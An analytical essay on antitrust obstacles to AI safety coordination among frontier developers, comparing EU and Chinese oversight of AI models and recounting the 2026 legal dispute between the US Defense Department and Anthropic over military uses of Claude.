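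The Commission will also give informal guidance on some new kinds of cooperation. In July 2025 it gave such guidance to port operators that wanted to set common specifications for electric container-handling equipment and buy it together. AI developers could ask for similar guidance.

### The companies' request for a waiver

American companies have had less guidance than usual since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies said the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance", according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead, according to the American Action Forum. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements, and the Competitive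 Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for safe harbours covering work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) noted that the agencies also remained focused on enforcement against the sharing of sensitive information. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

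Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2023. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". He wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

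The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving his personal opinion and named no company. Outside critics agreed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. That accusation is hard to reconcile with a plan that would also slow the leader, but a leader has the most to gain if everyone slows down and keeps their current position. Ferguson's objection is stronger because regulation could keep out new competitors whatever the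 companies' motives.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They want triple damages and an injunction, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and cite his remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

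Making an offer in public is no defence. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose an end to a price war. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the AI companies agreed to do something, and praising an essay is weak evidence of that. OpenAI confirmed that it had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but the work concerned a standards body, so the confirmation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The case shows why companies should keep standards separate from slowdowns, since letting SAFA coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested for his own proposed body, could expose its ordinary testing work to the same lawsuits.

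Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No exemption was in force when the customers sued. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. According to the headline, the administration regards the request as "moat-digging".

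The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, canvassed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Several recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department can work quickly, and in 2020 it and the FTC promised answers within seven days on projects related to COVID-19. SAFA's founders do not appear to have published a request for such a letter. They should ask for one before the body starts work, although a letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

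Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' critics and supporters assume. One little-used option is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. It would suit an emergency pause better than a private agreement would, because the companies would have to justify each step to someone outside the industry.

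For now, the White House and the Joint Commitment both encourage the companies to agree on standards, while the FTC's chairman has warned against the exemption they might need for part of that work. An official's encouragement gives the companies little legal protection, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that tacit approval from government employees did not make a price-fixing scheme lawful.

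Felstead points out that a statute would largely solve the problem of joint delay, because a company that obeys a legal duty to stop is not conspiring with its competitors. By November, Amodei had proposed such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including compulsory testing, audits and speed limits on AI development. Congress would then have to decide how fast companies may develop AI, and smaller developers could at least argue their case in public before the limits applied to them.

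## Whether industry agreement has to come first

With a statute that limited the speed of AI development, government would act before the industry had agreed. The White House wanted the industry to go first, and told SAFA's founders to agree among themselves. The European Union and China had already written rules for AI models without waiting for companies to agree, so their experience is a test of whether predictable oversight requires industry agreement first.

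### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. All these companies must document their models. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how companies should meet these duties, and makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for organising a code of practice that does.

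The AI Office started the work in autumn 2024. It chose independent experts, many of them academics, to lead four working groups and write the text. Developers, researchers, campaign groups and national governments commented on three drafts. The process had nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The experts were due to finish in May 2025, as IAPP noted, but delivered the final version on 10 July, less than a month before the duties took effect.

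The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Developers that sign it promise to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, test each model against them and send the AI Office a report before release.

IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, announced the first full list of signatories that August. The list included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer signed either, although Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the Act covers them if they offer their models in the EU.

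Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. For those that signed, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code, and says this offers "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Meta, which didn't sign, has to show in some other way that it meets the Act, and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

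The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can demand documents, get access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

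### Registration in China

China's regulators moved earlier and gave companies less say. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI, which exempt research and internal use. Before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register. Provincial officials do the first review, and the national regulator makes the final decision. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

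In February 2024, a state standards committee called TC260 set numerical requirements for meeting the broad rules. Chinese companies take part in the committee's work but do not control it. Its document lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and describes how companies should test for them. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025.

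These tests are more precise than anything the Frontier Model Forum has published, and China wrote them without needing an agreement among developers. But they mostly measure political and other harmful content, and are little use for deciding whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Even with these numbers, officials have plenty of discretion over what counts as acceptable. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear, asked other companies for advice, and passed after months of guessing and adjusting.

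| | EU code and AI Act | China's registration system |
|---|---|---|
| Known criteria | Clear on procedure; each company defines acceptable risk, and the AI Office may disagree | Published numerical tests, but vague rules on content |
| Like cases alike | One enforcer and one text; non-signers can expect closer scrutiny | One procedure for public services; the regulator doesn't publish refusals |
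| Notice and a chance to answer | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply before a fine, then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice | A company can fix its model and reapply, sometimes without clear reasons |
| Stability | Model duties started on time; legislators postponed other parts of the Act | Rules have grown in steps, but political priorities can override them |

The EU does better overall than China, mainly because a court can review its regulator's decisions. China's system is weakest on stability. In November 2020, for example, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The EU has been steadier on AI models. Companies pressed for a delay in 2025 and the Commission refused, so the duties on models stayed the same when the high-risk rules were later postponed. But the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months,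 so companies don't yet know what it will do if it thinks a signatory's limits are too lax.

Legislators created the duties first, the Commission then chose who would write the code, and companies signed last. When Meta refused to sign, the duties still applied to it. A supporter of industry agreement could object that the code is an industry agreement, since companies helped to shape it and then signed it, but the order of events counts against this.

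### Proposals from Amodei and Altman

Two of the chief executives whose companies are planning SAFA also want governments to act without waiting for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published soon after the June executive order, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tests could be run by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release, but only over one of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

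Anthropic's companion proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives more of the criteria. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so the proposal would cover models that state law may not. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder, and a rating and assignment system would prevent them from choosing a lenient evaluator.

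Amodei's November plan added more direct controls on development. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, would work inside each company. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human control. One version would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. If Congress made this a requirement, one company's practice would become law without the industry having agreed on it.

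Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have called for legislation, but Stanton (2026) expects in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may resist it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman would put the main authority at the international level. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his proposal as a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The forum would give members a strong reason to comply by using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

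One certificate accepted in many countries would save developers from meeting a different test in each. But governments would have to agree on the forum first, which could take longer than an agreement among five companies. Washington's leading role would also make it harder to separate technical criteria from foreign policy. After the June letter, foreign governments might reasonably ask what would stop the United States from cutting off a country with a valid certificate.

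### The case for industry going first

Amodei himself has made a strong case for waiting. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous, but not exactly how, or how best to test for the danger. Officials often lack the information to regulate a complicated industry well, and they may not foresee a new technology's effects until those effects have become hard to manage. A law written too early could have given companies pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that legislators could later use what companies disclosed to write narrower rules.

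The history of the EU AI Act supports this argument. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, classified AI mainly by use and contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the next year, and legislators had to add those rules while the bill was under negotiation. When the experts wrote the code's safety chapter, they could draw on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published and used, none of which existed in 2021.

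Officials need knowledge that developers have, but they can get it from companies that disagree with each other. The code's drafters could read three different frameworks and choose among them. Regulators can also require companies to disclose their tests, run their own, or hire people who used to work at a developer. Industry agreement doesn't have to come first, though it makes all this faster and reduces the chance that a company will fight the result in court.

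The government's lack of staff is a better reason to rely on industry than its lack of a common text. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The effectiveness of such a rule depends on the agency's staff and tools. The institute also noted that, with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors. An adequately funded agency could manage that many companies.

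### Why officials can ignore a standard

Suppose every leading developer adopted the same test, an independent auditor confirmed that a model had passed, and the Commerce Secretary restricted the model anyway. In most areas of regulation, the developer could ask a court to overturn the decision as arbitrary, and the audit would be its best evidence. The agency would have to explain why it disregarded the result.

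The U.S. Code exempts nearly all export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The Commerce Department must offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking an export control, but not before it imposes the control.

A developer still has two kinds of argument. One is that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress granted it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review makes this kind of argument, saying that the June letter required a licence for the models themselves, although giving people access to a model may not count as an export. A safety test result would be irrelevant to that question.

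The other argument is constitutional. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington did not review the president's judgment of the danger, but held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it. An AI developer might win the same right and could then present its audit to officials, but they could still decide against the developer.

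### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The longest conflict between the US government and an AI developer in 2026 was over how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

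The facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) are largely undisputed. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

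Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he made the formal designation under two separate laws.

A technical standard could have settled part of the argument about weapons. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and a test could measure how often it chose the wrong target. But Hegseth, who had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, objected to a supplier having a veto. The two sides also disagreed about whether existing law protected Americans well enough from the surveillance AI makes possible, which is not a question a benchmark can settle.

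Anthropic had already met demanding government standards. The department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud security authorisations for unclassified data. These approvals did not help Anthropic once the contract talks failed.

There is a serious argument for the department's position. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions. But the department could have solved this problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

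Two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing other business with the company. Lin noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and had written that "we are very close here".

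On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the second law, a 2018 statute on government purchasing. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the court read the law as covering what a supplier does, regardless of motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a company openly enforcing its contract.

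The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was excluded, because the government had shown no urgency. The appeals court accepted a chance to respond afterwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March, 15 days after notifying Anthropic of the exclusion, and rejected the company's reply on 3 June.

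CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling could make any technology supplier's ordinary licence terms a security risk. CCIA is a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, but Henderson raised a similar concern. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

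Developers might have had more leverage if they had all refused the same two uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and a united refusal would have taken away that option. But a joint refusal to deal with a customer could violate antitrust law. Congress could settle the matter without that risk by deciding what the military may do with AI.

### New administrations and different states

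Elections can undo an understanding between companies and officials even if both sides have kept to it. In July 2023, seven developers made the same pledges to the Biden administration. That October, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

Companies couldn't have prevented export policy from changing direction twice by agreeing on a safety test. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, Commerce published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation", as Just Security recounts. Thirteen months later, the department used a private letter to require licences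 for two models.

Agreement helps more with differences between states. If companies agreed to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, they could use the same procedure in California. They could also design one annual audit to satisfy Illinois and any state that copied it. But companies can't stop another state from making an incompatible demand, and only Congress can replace the state laws with a single rule. Even the limited federal override that Anthropic would accept would leave states free to regulate subjects such as child safety.

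### What needs a statute

| Part of predictability | What companies can supply by agreement | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Known criteria | A precise test and a proposed pass mark | A duty on officials to use published criteria |
| Like cases alike | A common measure that exposes unequal treatment | A right to challenge unequal treatment |
| Notice and a chance to answer | Early warnings, shared evidence and a contact at each company | A duty to give reasons and hear the company before acting |
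| Stability | A regular timetable for revising the standard | Limits on how quickly officials can change the rules |

Officials can also publish criteria without the companies' agreement, as the EU and China have done. The Constitution already gives companies some right to notice, but the Anthropic cases show that they can't always be sure of getting it in time. A statute can't guarantee stability, since a later Congress can repeal it, but repeal is slower and more public than a letter from a cabinet secretary.

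The emergency exception would be the most important detail in such a statute. Officials need one because some dangers can't wait for a hearing. But the 2018 purchasing law also normally requires advance notice, and Hegseth avoided giving it by declaring the matter urgent. Congress could make an emergency restriction on a model expire after 14 days unless the government had given the developer its unclassified evidence, heard the reply and explained in writing why any safety assessment the model had passed was not enough. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so Commerce would have had to take those steps or let the controls lapse.
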